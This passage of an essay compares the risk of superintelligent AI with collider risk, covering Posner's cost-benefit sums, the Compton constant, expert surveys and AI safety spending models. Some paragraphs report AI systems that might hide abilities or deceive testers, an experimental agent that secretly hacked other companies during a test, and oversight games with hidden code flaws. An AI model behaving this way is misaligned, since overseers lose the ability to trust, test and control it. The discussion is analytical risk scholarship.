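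Small risks also add up over a series of models. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he might accept a 2 per cent chance of extinction in return for AI's potential benefits. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) warns against applying a limit like this to each release separately. If every release carried an independent 2 per cent risk, the chance of surviving *n* releases would be 0.98ⁿ, which drops below one half at the thirty-fifth release. Assuming independence is pessimistic if the models share most of their design, because a method that was safe for one might well be safe for the next ten, but not if each model is more capable than the last and the risk rises with capability.

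The clearest advantage of AI over colliders seems to be that it can be tested first. Physicists could find out by experiment whether colliding gold nuclei makes strangelets only by colliding them, whereas a company can examine an AI system before selling it. Häggström describes OpenAI's first testing framework, from 2023, which rated each model's danger in four areas: hacking, help with weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and acting independently. A model's overall rating was the worst of the four.

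Häggström thinks such tests have seemed adequate mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to defeat them. No set of tests can cover everything that millions of users will try, and users kept finding new abilities in GPT-4 for months after its release in 2023. A sufficiently clever system might also hide its abilities from the testers. Testing itself carries risk, because a company has to run a system to test it. In July 2026 Democracy Now! reported OpenAI's disclosure that one of its experimental agents had secretly hacked into several other companies during what was supposed to be a controlled test.

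Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, debated Tegmark in late 2025 on *Superintelligence*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Ball doubts that anyone can discover by speculation whether a superintelligence is safe. He thinks somebody has to build at least large parts of it and study them in a confined setting. If he is right, people can separate testing from release, but not fully from creating the hazard. In that respect a very capable system is more like a collider than ordinary software is.

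A good test result may show only how an AI system behaves in tests, because its behavior varies with its instructions, its tools, the people it deals with, and perhaps with signs that it is being tested. Häggström cites experiments from 2024 that he takes as strong evidence that leading models were close to being able to deceive their testers. A gold nucleus, by contrast, behaves the same way whether or not its safety is being tested, and the evidence from the Moon depends on that regularity.

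Responsiveness also gives people some control. Developers can retrain a system, cut off its access to the internet or keep it away from important equipment, so the danger from AI depends partly on decisions that nobody has made yet. The danger from a collider depends on facts of nature, such as the forces between quarks, which physicists can try to discover but cannot change.

The possibility that the safety argument is wrong matters more for AI than for colliders. Even if the reasoning about black holes were wrong, a disaster would still require several unlikely physical events. But a company that reasoned wrongly about a superintelligence might already be running a system with both the ability and a reason to take control, so a modest chance of error in the argument could leave a substantial chance of disaster.

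### Other risks to learn from

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) and three co-authors compared AI with biotechnology, nuclear weapons, global warming and asteroids, but not with colliders. GCRI's *Lessons for Artificial Intelligence from Other Global Risks* summarizes their 2022 chapter, in which each comparison concerns a different feature of AI. Like AI, biotechnology is both risky and useful. Nuclear weapons also had great strategic importance, and governments raced to build them. Global warming comes partly from powerful, profit-seeking companies, some of which tried to play down the danger. Officials once laughed at the risk from asteroids, but governments learned to take it seriously.

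Baum and his co-authors draw several general lessons. The severity of a risk may not be enough to make anyone act on it. People's incentives and culture affect how they see a risk, perhaps most when its size is uncertain. Attempts to reduce a risk often depend on support from the people who would lose from them. Broader political conditions shape both the risk and the response.

The climate comparison fits AI only in part. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind acknowledged the danger by signing a public statement about the risk of extinction, and their companies carried on building AI. Tegmark says that company leaders tell him privately that superintelligence is more or less inevitable, and so dangerous that only they can build it safely. Incentives may influence their views too, but they have led these leaders to trust themselves with the risk rather than deny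 it.

These comparisons help explain how people will behave, which the collider comparison does badly. They do not help estimate how likely the disaster is, which the collider physicists tried to do.

### The Compton constant

In 2025 Tegmark and three of his students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed that AI companies should have to calculate the probability that people will lose control of a superintelligence. They called this probability the "Compton constant", after Arthur Compton, who is supposed to have set a limit of three in a million on the chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* reports that Tegmark put the constant at 90 per cent. He said it was not enough for companies to feel good about their systems and that they "have to calculate the percentage".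 He hoped that a calculation agreed on by several companies would create political pressure for safety measures.

The students' paper, *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, treats supervision as a contest between a weaker overseer and a stronger system. The researchers had existing models play games against each other. In one game, a player hides a flaw in computer code and the other looks for it. They then estimated how the overseer's chance of winning falls as the gap in ability grows. The results for existing models are measured, but getting a percentage for a superintelligence requires extending the curve to a system that does not exist and assuming that controlling it would resemble winning such games.

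Compton is also an awkward model because the bomb physicists' method did not produce a probability. Häggström sees a closer parallel in the wording of the reports. The physicists concluded in their 1946 report that more work was highly desirable. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI judged that the model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, and added that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks". The bomb test and the release of GPT-4 both went ahead despite the open questions.

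The probability would change if a company improved its methods or a government changed the rules. In the debate with Ball, Tegmark made his own high estimate conditional on AI continuing to have no regulator like the one for medicines.

Ball objected that nobody can prove a negative, and gave the example of aviation. Regulators check that the turbine blades and many other parts meet technical standards and that the suppliers manage risk properly, but they do not ask a manufacturer to prove that a plane will never crash. Tegmark replied that the government also wants an overall figure, such as the average number of flying hours between failures, and lets the company decide how to achieve it. Both accounts of aviation are plausible, but manufacturers can estimate a failure rate because planes have flown for millions of hours and some have crashed, and a superintelligence would have no comparable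 record.

Requiring the calculation might still be useful, even if nobody believed the result. Brookhaven's panel published its assumptions, which allowed Adrian Kent to find the weak ones. If a company had to explain how it reached its percentage, critics could examine its assumptions in the same way.

### Asking the experts

There is no calculation of the risk from AI, so people have asked AI researchers for their opinions. AI Impacts cites a 2022 survey in which the median answer was a 5 to 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe such as human extinction. In late 2023 Katja Grace and her colleagues ran a larger survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. Some estimated how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and their median answer was 5 per cent. Others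 answered a narrower question, about the same outcome happening because people could not control advanced AI, and their median answer was 10 per cent.

The two results are inconsistent if both measure a real probability. Disaster through loss of control is only one kind of AI disaster, so it cannot be more likely than AI disaster overall. The researchers were probably reacting to the wording, which made one route easier to imagine.

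Individual estimates vary far more than the survey medians:

| Who | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Close to certain | A powerful AI, built with current methods, kills everybody |
| Tegmark | 90 per cent | People lose control of a superintelligence |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | 10 per cent, or more than 50 | Extinction within 20 years (lower figure); "existential threat" (higher figure) |
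| Paul Christiano, former OpenAI researcher | 10 to 20 per cent | Extinction from AI |
| Two self-described AI optimists | About 1 per cent | A catastrophic AI takeover |
| Ball | 0.01 per cent | "Doom", which nobody defined |

Bensinger and colleagues report that Hinton called 10 per cent a reasonable number to give governments, but said on another occasion that he actually thought the risk was above 50 per cent. Ball later wrote that he had made up his figure on the spot because he did not consider the concept serious. The estimates also cover different events. For instance, people could lose control of an AI system without dying out.

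Survey medians like these summarize what researchers believe, whereas the physicists' bounds are calculated from a count of past collisions. Anyone who accepts the number of relevant collisions the Moon has undergone can calculate the same bound, and anyone who doesn't can say which assumption is wrong. The true probability of extinction could be well above or below a survey median. Surveying ten times as many researchers would measure their beliefs more precisely, but it would not reduce the uncertainty about the probability itself.

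Kent's method gives 400 million expected deaths for a 5 per cent chance that artificial intelligence kills eight billion people, compared with 120 for the Brookhaven collider. The two figures mean different things, because the collider figure is an upper limit set by evidence from stars and the other is based on a typical researcher's guess.

These opinions still matter to a decision. The case for running the Brookhaven collider depended on confidence in a well-tested theory. AI researchers have no such theory, and many do not think the disaster is remote. Even Ball's invented figure is about thirty times Compton's supposed limit. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, has said that even a 1 per cent chance of extinction would be unacceptable (Fortune, 2025).

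### What has happened to "decades"

Posner's book came out more than two decades ago. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks their progress by their time horizon. A system's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the system completes half the time. In March 2025 the best systems had a time horizon of about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 it had reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it would grow tenfold in a year, to 270 hours, or almost seven working weeks.

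Most of these are software tasks with answers that a computer can check, and models do worse on tasks without such answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can easily reward a model for a correct proof or a working program, but it is harder to reward good judgment about what to study next, which a superintelligence would also need.

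Kurzweil's idea that machines would rapidly surpass human intelligence usually assumes that AI will speed up AI research. Some evidence for this now exists. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and estimated that Anthropic was improving them on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of it to AI assistance. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

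The estimate is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Outsiders also cannot fully check it. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

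In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the forecasters Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that METR's figures imply a speed-up of about 1.7 times from AI alone. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless people deliberately slow down. They use the term for roughly the point at which a company would choose having only AI researchers over having only the best human researchers in the world. Before METR's report, the forecaster who expected this soonest gave even odds of it happening before 2029. The new date depends heavily on one uncertain estimate from one company, and on progress carrying over from tasks with clear answers to research that requires judgment.

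Posner thought nanomachines and intelligent machines could wait because there was time to prepare. The delay has done little harm so far with nanomachines, because nobody has built the kind he feared, but the time he was counting on for AI may be nearly over. Even if the forecasters are wrong by ten years, that is less time than CERN took to get from approving the Large Hadron Collider to switching it on.

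## Putting a price on extinction

To decide whether a risky project should go ahead, a government needs to know what the project is worth, how likely a disaster is and how much it would cost. The physicists who assessed the Brookhaven collider looked only at the likelihood of a disaster. Posner put dollar values on the experiments and the disaster to work out whether the experiments justified the risk. Economists have since used similar arithmetic to ask how much to spend on preventing an AI catastrophe.

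### The Brookhaven calculation

The collider cost $600 million to build, and Posner, in his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic, puts its running costs at $130 million a year. Nobody had put a dollar value on the experiments, so he made what he called a "wild guess" that they were worth $250 million a year for ten years. He used a cost of $600 trillion for human extinction. Parson explains that Posner took the six billion people then alive, doubled the number to account for future people who would never be born, and valued each of the 12 billion lives at $50,000.

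Posner's guess at the chance of a strangelet disaster, which lay between the physicists' upper bounds, was 1 in 10 million a year. Multiplying that by $600 trillion gives an expected loss of $60 million a year. Over ten years, the simple totals are:

| Item | Ten-year total |
|---|---|
| Benefits of the experiments | $2.5 billion |
| Building the collider | −$0.6 billion |
| Running it | −$1.3 billion |
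| Expected loss from extinction | −$0.6 billion |
| Balance | 0 |

On these totals the collider exactly breaks even. Posner wrote that its costs exceed its benefits, but this is true only after discounting, because the building cost comes at the start and the benefits arrive over the following decade. Parson uses a discount rate of 3 per cent, at which $1 a year for ten years is worth $8.53 now. In millions of dollars:

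Without the risk: (250 − 130) × 8.53 − 600 = 424

With the risk: (250 − 130 − 60) × 8.53 − 600 = −88

The project therefore gains about $0.4 billion if the risk is ignored and loses about $0.1 billion if it is counted.

A gain of $424 million over ten years is equivalent to $49.7 million a year, so the collider fails the test once the expected annual loss from extinction exceeds that amount. Dividing $49.7 million by $600 trillion gives a break-even probability of about 1 in 12 million a year. Posner's verdict therefore depended on the risk being 1 in 10 million rather than 1 in 12 million, and no physicist claimed to know it that precisely. Valuing the experiments at $261 million a year instead of $250 million would also have reversed the result.

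The next table changes one of Posner's figures at a time. Most of the alternatives come from Parson, who thought that some people would value the experiments at $1 billion a year and that a conventional value of life would make extinction 40 to 100 times as costly.

| Change to Posner's figures | Gain or loss, counting the risk | Break-even risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | −$0.09 billion | 1 in 12 million |
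| Benefits of $200 million a year | −$0.5 billion | None: it loses money even without the risk |
| Benefits of $1 billion a year | +$6.3 billion | 1 in 750,000 |
| Risk of 1 in 500 million a year | +$0.4 billion | 1 in 12 million |
| $2 million per life | −$20 billion | 1 in 480 million |
| $5 million per life | −$51 billion | 1 in 1.2 billion |

The calculation also covers the decision to build the collider, but the machine had been running for four years when Posner's book came out, and the $600 million spent on building it could not be recovered. Someone deciding whether to keep it running would compare annual benefits of $120 million, after running costs, with an expected annual loss of $60 million, and would keep it open. On Posner's figures, closing it makes sense only if the annual risk is above 1 in 5 million or the annual benefits, before running costs, are below $190 million.

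Posner wanted the collider closed because he thought its benefits were actually much smaller than his guess. The experiments would satisfy scientific curiosity about the early universe, and he doubted that taxpayers should pay for that. Parson reports that Posner later put the true value near zero or below. But a machine that costs $130 million a year to run and produces nothing of value is a bad investment even if it is perfectly safe. The danger of extinction therefore adds little to his case, which depends mainly on his low opinion of the research.

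A break-even probability is more useful when the precaution is cheap. Suppose Freitas's proposed moratorium on self-copying, foraging machines would cost $1 million a year in lost research. With extinction priced at $600 trillion, the moratorium would be worthwhile if it removed a yearly extinction risk of more than 1 in 600 million. People whose estimates of the risk differed by a factor of a thousand could still all support it.

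### The value of a life when the risk is tiny

Posner's value of $50,000 per life is surprisingly low, given that he used $7 million elsewhere. Parson explains that Posner cut the value a hundredfold for any risk of death below one in a million. This cut comes on top of the proportional fall in what people would pay to avoid a smaller risk. At $7 million a life, someone would pay only 70 cents to avoid a 1 in 10 million risk of death, and Posner's cut would reduce that to less than one cent.

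Posner had three arguments for the cut, and Parson finds none of them "remotely persuasive":

- Studies of what people pay for safety do not cover such small risks. Parson replies that they hardly could, since the sums would be a few dollars at most, and that a lack of evidence does not support a lower value.
- People tend to ignore tiny risks. Parson agrees that they often do, but they tend to overestimate a tiny risk if it is unfamiliar, uncontrollable or dreaded, as a strangelet would be.
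- The value people put on their lives changes when a risk is very large, so it might also change when a risk is very small. The Harvard Crimson gives Posner's example of Russian roulette, which most people would play only for an enormous sum, if at all. Parson answers that standard theory accounts for this change at high risks, and that the same theory gives a constant value of life once the risk falls below about 1 in 1,000.

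The cut also leads to the strange result that killing a quarter of humanity costs five times as much as killing all of it. Posner considered an asteroid two kilometers wide that kills 1.5 billion people, with a probability of about 1 in 250,000 a year. This probability is above his threshold, so he valued each life at $2 million, for a total of $3 quadrillion (3,000 trillion). An asteroid ten kilometers wide that kills everybody is much less likely, so the cut applies, and he priced it at $600 trillion.

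The price can even depend on the period chosen. Posner points out that a 1 in 75 million yearly chance of a large asteroid strike is about 1 in 750,000 over a century, and he recommends using the longer period to bring the danger into focus. But 1 in 750,000 is above his threshold, so each life would be worth a hundred times more even though the underlying risk is the same.

Parson adds that the cut does not weaken Posner's conclusions, because Posner used it only to get minimum figures for the cost of extinction. If more protection is worthwhile at $50,000 a life, it is even more worthwhile at $5 million. For the collider, though, a higher value makes the answer depend on probabilities too small to check. If the risk were as high as Dar and colleagues' bound of 1 in 500 million a year, the machine would narrowly pass the test at $2 million a life but fail it at $5 million.

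### Working backwards from what governments spend

Posner also ran the expected-cost calculation, C = P × L, in reverse, a method he calls inverse cost-benefit analysis. If a government spends C to prevent a disaster that would cost L, its spending implies a probability of P = C/L. A government that spends $1 billion to avert a loss of $100 billion is acting as if the disaster had a 1 per cent chance of happening. If the implied probability is far below independent estimates, the government may be spending too little.

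Posner applied this method to bioterrorism, on which the American government was spending about $2 billion a year. He imagined an attack that killed 100 million Americans, which at $7 million a life would cost $700 trillion. He raised this to $1 quadrillion to allow for other harm, which Reason magazine, reporting on one of his talks, describes as pain and suffering. Dividing $2 billion by $1 quadrillion gives an implied probability of 1 in 500,000 a year, which seemed too low to him.

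The table adds the other cases that Parson discusses.

| Danger | Yearly spending | Loss | Implied risk per year | Other estimates per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bioterrorist attack | $2 billion | $1 quadrillion | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 (Parson's guess) |
| Ten-kilometer asteroid | $4 million | $600 trillion | 1 in 150 million | 1 in 50 million to 1 in 100 million |
| Two-kilometer asteroid | $4 million | $3 quadrillion | 1 in 750 million | 1 in 250,000 |
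| Strangelet | $1 million | $600 trillion | 1 in 600 million | Upper bounds only |

The two asteroid rows divide the same $4 million by different losses, so the spending looks about right in one and 3,000 times too small in the other. The strangelet row uses Parson's generous estimate of what the safety reviews cost. Posner said that nobody was spending anything to reduce the risk, and with spending at zero the method would give a probability of zero however dangerous the collider was. The method suits dangers that governments spend money to reduce, such as asteroids, but not a collider, where the obvious precaution is to stop running it, or a self-replicating machine that nobody has built.

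Small mistakes in the inputs can also change the conclusion. For abrupt climate change, Posner left out government spending on energy technology, and an arithmetic error made the implied probability ten times too small. Parson corrected both and moved the disaster a few decades into the future, which raised the implied probability to about 1 in 10,000 a year. That was within the range of expert opinion, so the spending might have been about right after all.

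Posner compares his method to working out a probability from an insurance premium, but premiums for extreme events are a poor guide to probability. *Catastrophes and insurance*, another chapter in the same volume, explains that underwriters add a charge for uncertainty regardless of their computer models' results. By custom, they never price a large risk as if a total loss were less frequent than once in a hundred years.

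A deeper problem, which Posner acknowledges, is that the total expected cost of a disaster does not determine how much more to spend on preventing it. Suppose a disaster has an expected cost of $10 billion, and the first $1 billion the government spends on prevention reduces that to $500 million. Spending another billion to remove the remaining $500 million would be a waste, even though the original expected cost was ten times the budget.

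Parson works out when Posner's formula gives the right answer. Let E be the yearly spending, and suppose that it reduces the probability according to P = kE⁻ᵃ, where k is a constant. The number a measures how well the spending works, because raising E by 1 per cent lowers P by about a per cent. The total cost to society is the spending plus the expected loss:

E + L × kE⁻ᵃ

This total is lowest when one more dollar of spending saves exactly one dollar of expected loss:

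1 = a × L × kE⁻ᵃ⁻¹

Multiplying both sides by E, and writing P for kE⁻ᵃ, gives E = aPL, or E/L = aP.

Posner's formula treats E/L as equal to P, which is correct only if a equals 1. Suppose a is 0.02 for bioterrorism, so extra money does little good. The existing $2 billion is then the ideal amount if the true probability is 1 in 10,000, but the formula gives 1 in 500,000. A gap between the implied and estimated probabilities may therefore mean that the government spends too little or that the available precautions do not work very well. Posner offered the gap only as a clue when the two numbers are very far apart, and Parson is fairly tolerant of that limited use.

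### What rough numbers are good for

Many readers thought Posner should never have attempted these sums, and the reviewer in Mises Daily considered the $600 trillion figure an unintended proof that the whole approach is absurd. But a government that runs a collider is already acting as if the experiments are worth more than the risk, even if it refuses to put a price on extinction. It would help to know whether anybody has compared the two.

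Posner admitted that his figures were arbitrary and, according to Rosen, argued that even arbitrary figures could lead to more reasoned decisions. He was willing to leave out the dollar value of extinction if people would not accept one. Congress could then hear that the collider had one chance in 10 million of destroying the world, and that closing it would avoid that risk but lose $2.1 billion in benefits. This is probably a better way to present the choice, because legislators can judge for themselves how bad extinction would be. But the $2.1 billion is a guess at ten years of benefits, discounted at 3 per cent, and it does not subtract the money saved by not running the machine. After subtracting those savings, the net cost of closing it would be about $1 billion.

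Rosen asks what the elaborate calculations were for if they can end in such a simple statement. He also doubts that the public would use them, since psychologists have found that people judge risks largely by feeling. He concludes that such choices involve disputed values and must be settled through politics, not by experts. Parson mostly agrees about the collider, where he thinks people would choose figures to justify a decision they had already made on other grounds. But he still thinks trying to put numbers on the problem is useful, because it forces people to ask what a research facility is worth to society.

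The Harvard physicist Gary Feldman raised a different objection, telling The Harvard Crimson that comparing risks and benefits is useful only if the risk is not zero, and that the strangelet risk is close enough to zero that the comparison doesn't help. Feldman may well be right about strangelets, but deciding how close to zero is close enough requires comparing risks and benefits. On Posner's figures, the risk has to be below 1 in 12 million a year.

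The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff (2005), in *Thinking about the indeterminate*, sees a modest role for economics here. If risk analysts cannot say how large the threats are, economists cannot work out the best way to divide money between them. Fischhoff calls this the weakest link in Posner's argument, since no one can tell that society is doing too little about some risks and too much about others without knowing how large they are. Economics can still help people ask better questions, such as whether to discount future lives like future income, or whether later generations will be richer and better able to handle the problems they inherit. It can do this without pricing everything, since a careful list of what a disaster would destroy can include the loss of species without giving it a dollar value.

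Fischhoff also approves of looking at many small risks together, because people tend to consider each decision on its own. Only about one car trip in 5 million ends in a fatal accident, yet about one American in 100 dies in traffic. This point supports Posner's wider project better than it supports any single calculation. Although a tiny risk from one experiment may be no reason to worry, a society that accepts every such experiment needs to keep track of the combined risk.

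### When nobody knows the probability

Nobody can calculate an expected cost without a probability. Sunstein (2005), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment*, a review essay that covers Posner's book, defends cost-benefit analysis in general but accepts that regulators sometimes lack the probabilities it requires. He suggests that they might then follow a rule called maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad.

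The worst outcome of running a collider is the end of the Earth, and the worst outcome of closing it is the loss of some physics, so maximin favors closing it, however valuable the experiments are. But people can imagine a disaster for almost any new machine, so regulators who always followed maximin would approve very little. Maximin also ignores what people know about the probability of disaster, and the Brookhaven physicists knew a good deal. The case for maximin is stronger with a superintelligence, because people know much less about the probability of disaster there.

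Sunstein is much more critical of the precautionary principle, a family of rules that call for protection against a serious harm before anyone has proved it. His main objection is that precautions create new risks, so a rule against taking risks can forbid the precautions it seems to require. In Posner's bioterrorism example, for instance, hiring more people to defend against biological attacks also increases the number who know how to carry one out. Mass death could follow whether or not they are hired, so maximin gives no clear reason to prefer either choice.

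In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2007), Sunstein set out a narrower rule for the worst disasters. He argued that people often fail to appreciate how large the expected cost of a catastrophe is and, like Posner, he expected politicians to put off precautions. He therefore wanted regulators to give special attention to catastrophic harm, even when it is unlikely. They should begin with the expected cost if they can estimate the probability. If they cannot, they may have reason to guard against the worst case, but they should still consider what the precaution costs and what new dangers it creates. This is more sensible than maximin alone, though it leaves the difficult judgment about cost to the regulator.

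The 2005 essay also questions whether the amount people will pay is always the right measure of what safety is worth. Poor people can't pay much, and what people buy as consumers may differ from what they would support as citizens after some thought. Posner's price for extinction avoids the first problem because it gives every life the same value, but it doesn't address the second. Someone might pay only a few cents to reduce their own risk of death and still think humanity's survival deserves a much larger public effort.

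The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman showed that very unlikely losses can dominate a cost-benefit calculation. Whether they do depends on how quickly the probabilities fall as the losses grow. Suppose that a loss of $1 trillion has a probability of 1 in 100, and that each loss ten times larger is 100 times less likely. The expected costs are $10 billion, $1 billion, $0.1 billion and so on, for a total of about $11 billion, so the largest disasters add little to the total. If each loss ten times larger is only ten times less likely, every step adds another $10 billion, and the total keeps growing for as long as a worse disaster is possible.

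This kind of growth is possible when a distribution has a fat tail, meaning that the probabilities of extreme events shrink slowly. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that catastrophes tend to have fat tails because people have too little experience of extreme events to know how rare they are. He combined this with a standard assumption that each dollar matters more to people as they become poorer, without limit as their consumption approaches zero. Together, these imply that society should give up an unlimited amount to protect itself, a result known as the dismal theorem. To get a finite answer, an economist has to set a limit on how bad the worst outcome could be, such as Posner's $600 trillion, and the answer then depends heavily on that limit.

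Weitzman began with Posner's definition of a catastrophe and listed strangelets, nanotechnology and runaway computer systems among the dangers his own theorem might cover. He thought climate change was more worrying than any of them, but admitted this was perhaps little more than intuition.

The economist William Nordhaus objected that people do not behave in this way. According to Reason's *Wagging the "Fat Tail" of Climate Catastrophe*, he calculated that the theorem would have the world pay $10 trillion to remove a one in 100 billion chance of an asteroid strike. By Posner's reverse formula, this implies a loss of 10²⁴ dollars, more than a billion times Posner's own price for extinction. The example makes it hard to accept the theorem as a guide to budgets. But the $4 million a year that people actually spent on tracking asteroids is weak evidence of what they should spend, since Posner's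 complaint was that governments neglect such dangers. Weitzman thought his result was a reason for more caution about climate change, but he did not know how much more, and he did not recommend unlimited spending.

### The same arithmetic for AI

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) begins with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 per cent of the country's output, mostly by limiting their economic activity, in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large. American agencies value a statistical life at around $10 million, so removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to an average American, more than the country's yearly output per person of about $85,000. Spread over twenty years, the $100,000 comes to $5,000 a year, or roughly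 6 per cent of output per person.

This is what it would be worth to remove the risk completely, and spending may remove only part of it. Jones therefore includes the effectiveness of the spending, which Posner's reverse formula leaves out. If *s* is the share of output that a country spends on reducing the risk, the best share satisfies:

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here δ is the risk that remains, V is the value of a person's future life divided by a year's consumption, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. This is another form of Parson's E = aPL, with η in place of a. Jones first tries cautious values of 0.01 for η, 1 per cent for δ and 180 for V. Multiplying them gives 1.8 per cent, so spending nearly 2 per cent of output could be justified even if the spending were fairly ineffective.

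The full model needs more assumptions. In the main version, AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing everybody about ten years from now, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending a year's output would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, people who care only about their own lives should spend 15.8 per cent of output every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. For the United States, this would be more than $4 trillion a year.

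The recommended share depends heavily on the assumptions. It falls to 8.3 per cent if the original risk is 0.5 per cent, and to 5.9 per cent if money can remove only a fifth of the risk. It rises to 29.5 per cent if people also care about future generations as numerous as the present population. If the original risk is 0.1 per cent and nothing else changes, the recommended share is zero, because even the first dollar would do more good if spent on ordinary consumption. The difference between a 1 per cent and a 0.1 per cent risk is well within the range of expert disagreement, but it changes the recommendation from one of the largest public programs ever to no spending.

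To allow for this, Jones ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen values, including original risks between 0 and 2 per cent. Recommended spending averaged 8.1 per cent of output. It was at least 1 per cent in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in one-third. This is good evidence that the conclusion does not depend on one set of numbers. But Jones had to choose the ranges himself, and nobody has measured how much AI risk a given amount of money would remove. The model also assumes that somebody could find useful ways to spend trillions of dollars on the problem.

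In a set of slides, Jones (2025) also considers how much risk AI's benefits could justify, supposing that AI would raise economic growth to 10 per cent a year but carry a one-time chance of killing everyone. The acceptable risk depends mainly on how quickly extra consumption becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. Under one common assumption, they would accept a 33 per cent risk. If they care less about getting richer, as Posner also thought they should, the limit drops to 2 per cent or lower. But if AI also halved death rates, for instance by curing cancer and heart disease, even these more cautious people would accept a 25 per cent risk.

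In this last result, people consider only their own chances of dying and don't care whether they die of cancer or because of AI. Anyone who cares whether humanity continues would see a large difference, because other people survive when someone dies of cancer. Posner crudely allowed for this by doubling the number of lives lost.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, leave future generations out of their calculation. They think counting everyone who might ever live would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now, which voters in a democracy would not accept. Instead they ask whether the American government should spend more on preventing catastrophes even if it considers only American lives and uses its normal cost-benefit analysis.

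They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risk over the next century: 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for nuclear war. Combining these and assuming a constant rate gives a risk of about 1.85 per cent per decade. An average American would then have about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

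Shulman and Thornley propose a set of precautions, including better protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new germs, and research on AI safety. They expect the whole set to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit follows in three steps:

1. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points saves about 181,500 American lives on average, since a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of a population of 330 million.
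2. At $7 million each, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
3. Discounting at 7 per cent a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, which is still well above the cost.

About 80 per cent of this benefit would go to Americans who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost. With a higher value of life and a lower discount rate as well, the ratio rises above 20.

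These figures are easier to defend than Posner's because they rely on ordinary official values and don't require a price for humanity as a whole. Their weak point is the estimate of how much the precautions would reduce the risk. Shulman and Thornley support their figure of 0.1 percentage points by asking readers to imagine many possible versions of the world and judging that the precautions would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. If the true effect were below about 0.06 points, the precautions as a whole would fail the test at Shulman and Thornley's most cautious values.

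The totals also combine spending on pandemics and AI, which have very different justifications. Most of the money would go to protection against disease. Shulman and Thornley can justify this part without estimating the risk of extinction, because pandemics as bad as Covid-19, which cost the United States around $16 trillion, happen about once a century. AI accounts for more than half of the risk in Ord's estimates but at most $10 billion of the spending, and there is no comparable record of past AI disasters to justify that spending. At the same cautious values, $10 billion for AI safety and governance would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe this decade by about 1 in 65,000.

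## The case for slowing technology, and what slowing costs

Jones's model and Shulman and Thornley's plan involve spending on precautions while technology develops at its own pace. Posner also considered changing that pace. In the passages that MIRI collected, his only reason for slowing technology is that it causes the risks. That is not enough, because precautions can also reduce the risks, just as seat belts and speed limits both make driving safer. His work contains three better reasons, any of which could be true without the others: extra wealth does little for people who are already rich, precautions cost less when nobody has to hurry, and people who wait may learn something before they commit themselves.

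### What extra wealth is worth

Posner argued that in rich countries, more consumption is unlikely to make up for any extra risk of catastrophe that comes with it. According to Parson, he called this a "modest version of the precautionary principle". Posner noted that richer people are only slightly happier than poorer ones. As incomes rise, people also spend more on positional goods, which are valuable mainly because other people lack them. Growth cannot give everybody the house with the best view in town, for example. And people with comfortable lives dislike risking the healthy years they have left.

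Parson thinks this may well be right, but complains that Posner never states it precisely or says when he is relying on it. Later evidence is less favorable to Posner. In 2023 the psychologists Matthew Killingsworth, Daniel Kahneman and Barbara Mellers found that most Americans' happiness keeps rising with income well above $100,000 a year, though it levels off among the unhappiest fifth.

The argument also applies only to consumption in rich countries, not to health or to poor countries. New technology often spreads to poor countries, where extra income still buys food and clean water. And if comfortable people care more about staying alive than about buying more things, they have less reason to risk a catastrophe for a better phone, but more reason to want a cure for cancer.

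### Hurry, and the value of waiting

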